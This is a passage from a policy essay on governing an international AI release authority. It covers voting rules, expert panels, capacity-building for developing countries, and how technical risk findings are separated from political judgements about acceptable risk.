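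Recent surveys suggest that public support for international oversight of AI exists but is fragile. In a seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that citizens generally preferred international to national regulation, and safety to innovation. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans preferred multinational and public-private oversight even though they considered American dominance in AI very important. But Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that American support for international coordination on very advanced AI falls sharply when the question makes clear that the United States would give up control. The United States would give up control if it joined a council on which other countries could outvote it.

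None of these surveys measured whether governments comply. An American president could ignore public support for a treaty, and an African government might reject a ruling that most of its citizens had never heard of. An equal say may matter much more to governments than it did to the people in the experiment, because governments would cast the votes.

### A proposal to combine rigour and legitimacy

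Before the UN created its AI panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed separate bodies for experts and governments. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write an annual report, and a council of 40 states would approve it. The General Assembly would elect the states for three years, perhaps with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. By custom, the leading AI countries would always have a place.

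The committee would exclude anyone working for a government or company, or earning substantial consulting fees from one. A UN office would propose the committee's members and the council would approve them as a group, which would give governments influence over the choice of experts. Four working groups would support the committee. Each would have 15 to 20 specialists, up to three of whom could have ties to industry, so companies could contribute knowledge without controlling the report.

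The most original part is that any state on the council could add a footnote recording its disagreement, but changing the experts' words would take a two-thirds majority. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. A single government could record its dissent but could not weaken the finding for everyone else, which it can do when a text needs consensus.

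Under the proposal, however, the council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the finished report if it could not reach consensus, so 14 states might hold up the whole report even though they could not change a sentence of it. Letting governments rewrite findings at all is also in tension with Lall's evidence that interference by states is the main threat to performance. Morse and colleagues defend political involvement as a way to make governments take the report seriously. The UN did not adopt the council of states.

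A release authority should keep the footnotes but drop the power to amend. That power is the only way governments on an advisory panel can influence the result, but on a release authority they would vote on the decision itself.

### Seats without expertise at home

In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a former IAEA insider argues that representation can hide weak technical capacity. Officials from developing countries held senior posts at the agency, but many of their countries had too few trained specialists to use nuclear science in medicine, farming or water management. The author sees the same pattern on the UN's AI panel. By the author's count, more than two-thirds of its members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality from there. The share is just under half if only listed nationality is counted.

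The account is one person's experience and mainly concerns staff rather than governors with a vote. Even so, the problem would be worse on a release authority than "empty" suggests. A delegate with no specialists at home would have to get advice elsewhere, and the American or Chinese embassy would readily provide it. The seat would then give an extra vote to a country that already had plenty of influence.

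Removing a country's seat because it lacks specialists would leave it with no say and still no specialists. Magaard argues that poorer countries have a shortage of AI audits mainly because they lack funding, not capacity, since people acquire skills when someone pays for the work. A seat could create some demand for that work, because a government that must soon vote on a model has a reason to employ someone who understands the case.

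Four kinds of support could help, though they deal with different problems.

Many governments still miss IPCC sessions, even though the panel helps developing countries with travel. Paying for delegations helps governments attend, but not if they have no official to spare. A release authority should instead pay for a technical adviser who works for a delegation all year and stays when the diplomat changes posts.

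Regional evaluation centres would do more, because several countries could share laboratories and staff that none could afford alone. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that high public debt leaves many developing countries little money for expensive AI policies. GovAI also recommends stronger regional bodies to give countries outside the frontier more of a voice. A centre in Nairobi could advise whichever East African government held the seat, so its expertise would remain available when the seat rotated.

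The centre would need regular work between applications. Magaard notes that a few development agencies and charities fund most of the important AI projects in these regions and could insist on independent evaluation. Contracts for those evaluations could keep the centre open, but its staff would not learn everything they need from them, since auditing software that predicts risks to children is very different from testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The authority would therefore also have to give the centre a share of its frontier testing.

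Secondments would let engineers from developing countries work on unpublished models at an established institute for a year or two. They would learn from real cases, but might not go home. According to Envoy, the IAEA has recruited many excellent professionals from developing countries. It also reports that poor research funding, weak infrastructure and limited career prospects discourage specialists trained abroad from returning. A secondment should therefore come with a guaranteed job to return to at a regional centre.

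Training has the same drawback if it leads to no job. Short courses would cost little and could still teach delegates what a test result means and which questions to ask, but they would not produce assessors. If money is short, the authority should fund the regional centres first, because the other three kinds of support work better when people have somewhere to apply what they learn.

### Knowledge that frontier states lack

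New members may know less about how to test a model but more about what will happen once people use it, whereas the argument about dilution assumes they know less about everything. The African Union's AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, lists environmental damage, failures such as bias and breaches of privacy, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The last group includes misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Assessors who worked only from a list of pathogens and cyberattacks would not look for these.

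Local evidence can also change what a test result means. Magaard found AI systems that scored people from populations absent from their training data, and performance claims that no longer held once auditors considered how common the problem was. Suppose a medical model detects 90% of patients with a disease but also flags 10% of healthy people. If one person in ten has the disease, half of those flagged are ill, but if only one in 100 has it, about one in 12 of those flagged is ill. A health ministry that knew the local rate would value the model very differently from an assessor who knew only its accuracy.

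Governments that rely on open models are also better placed to explain the harm a refusal would do. The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that having the most capable model matters less to the region than having AI that suits local conditions, remains available and does not depend on political favour. Even an excellent paid service from a foreign company might not remain available.

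Developing countries could share much of this knowledge with the council without having a vote. The authority could take evidence from hospitals, police forces and software companies in any country, and they might know more than a diplomat does. Governments can also exaggerate how much they depend on a model they want released. But testimony is easier to ignore than a vote, and members who need a developing country's support have a reason to ask what it knows. The value of this knowledge is therefore a reason to give developing countries seats, and for their representatives to keep in good contact with people at home who use AI.

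### Findings of fact and acceptable risk

Governments can disagree about a release even when they accept the same technical findings. Assessors might estimate that publishing a model would raise the chance of a deadly attack in the next year from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, and find that it would give rural clinics a diagnostic tool they could not otherwise afford. Two governments could accept both findings and still vote differently. Greater technical competence could improve the estimates, but it could not settle whether the benefit justifies the risk.

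| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| What can the model do once someone removes its safeguards? | Assessors, by testing it |
| How much does it add to models already available? | Assessors, by comparing them |
| How likely is serious harm? | Assessors, with a range and any dissenting views |
| Who would benefit, and could they use something else? | Assessors, with evidence from the countries concerned |
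| How much risk is the benefit worth? | The council |
| How much doubt is acceptable when nobody can reverse the decision? | The council |

Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* proposes a similar division between experts and the public, in which public priorities guide what the experts work on. This division is harder to maintain than the table suggests, because value judgements can enter the technical work. For example, a rule against models that give "substantial" help to an attacker requires someone to decide how much help is substantial. A stricter threshold will let fewer dangerous models through but keep more harmless ones private. The council should set the threshold before any application arrives, so that members cannot adjust it to suit a particular company.

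The choice of tests raises the same difficulty. If assessors measure help with pathogens but never check whether a model can run a convincing fraud in Hausa, the second risk will seem not to exist to anyone reading the file. Council members should be able to add tests, and the assessors should decide how to run them. Wording matters too. In the example, the assessors could write that the release would double the risk of an attack or that it would add one chance in 1,000. Both are accurate, but the first sounds much worse, so the file should include both.

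Expertise limits what a government can reasonably claim. If the assessors find that a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, a member that wants the model released should have to either state in writing that it accepts the risk or identify a specific fault in the test. Otherwise, a government could present a political choice as scientific doubt, and frontier states with large laboratories would be best equipped to do so.
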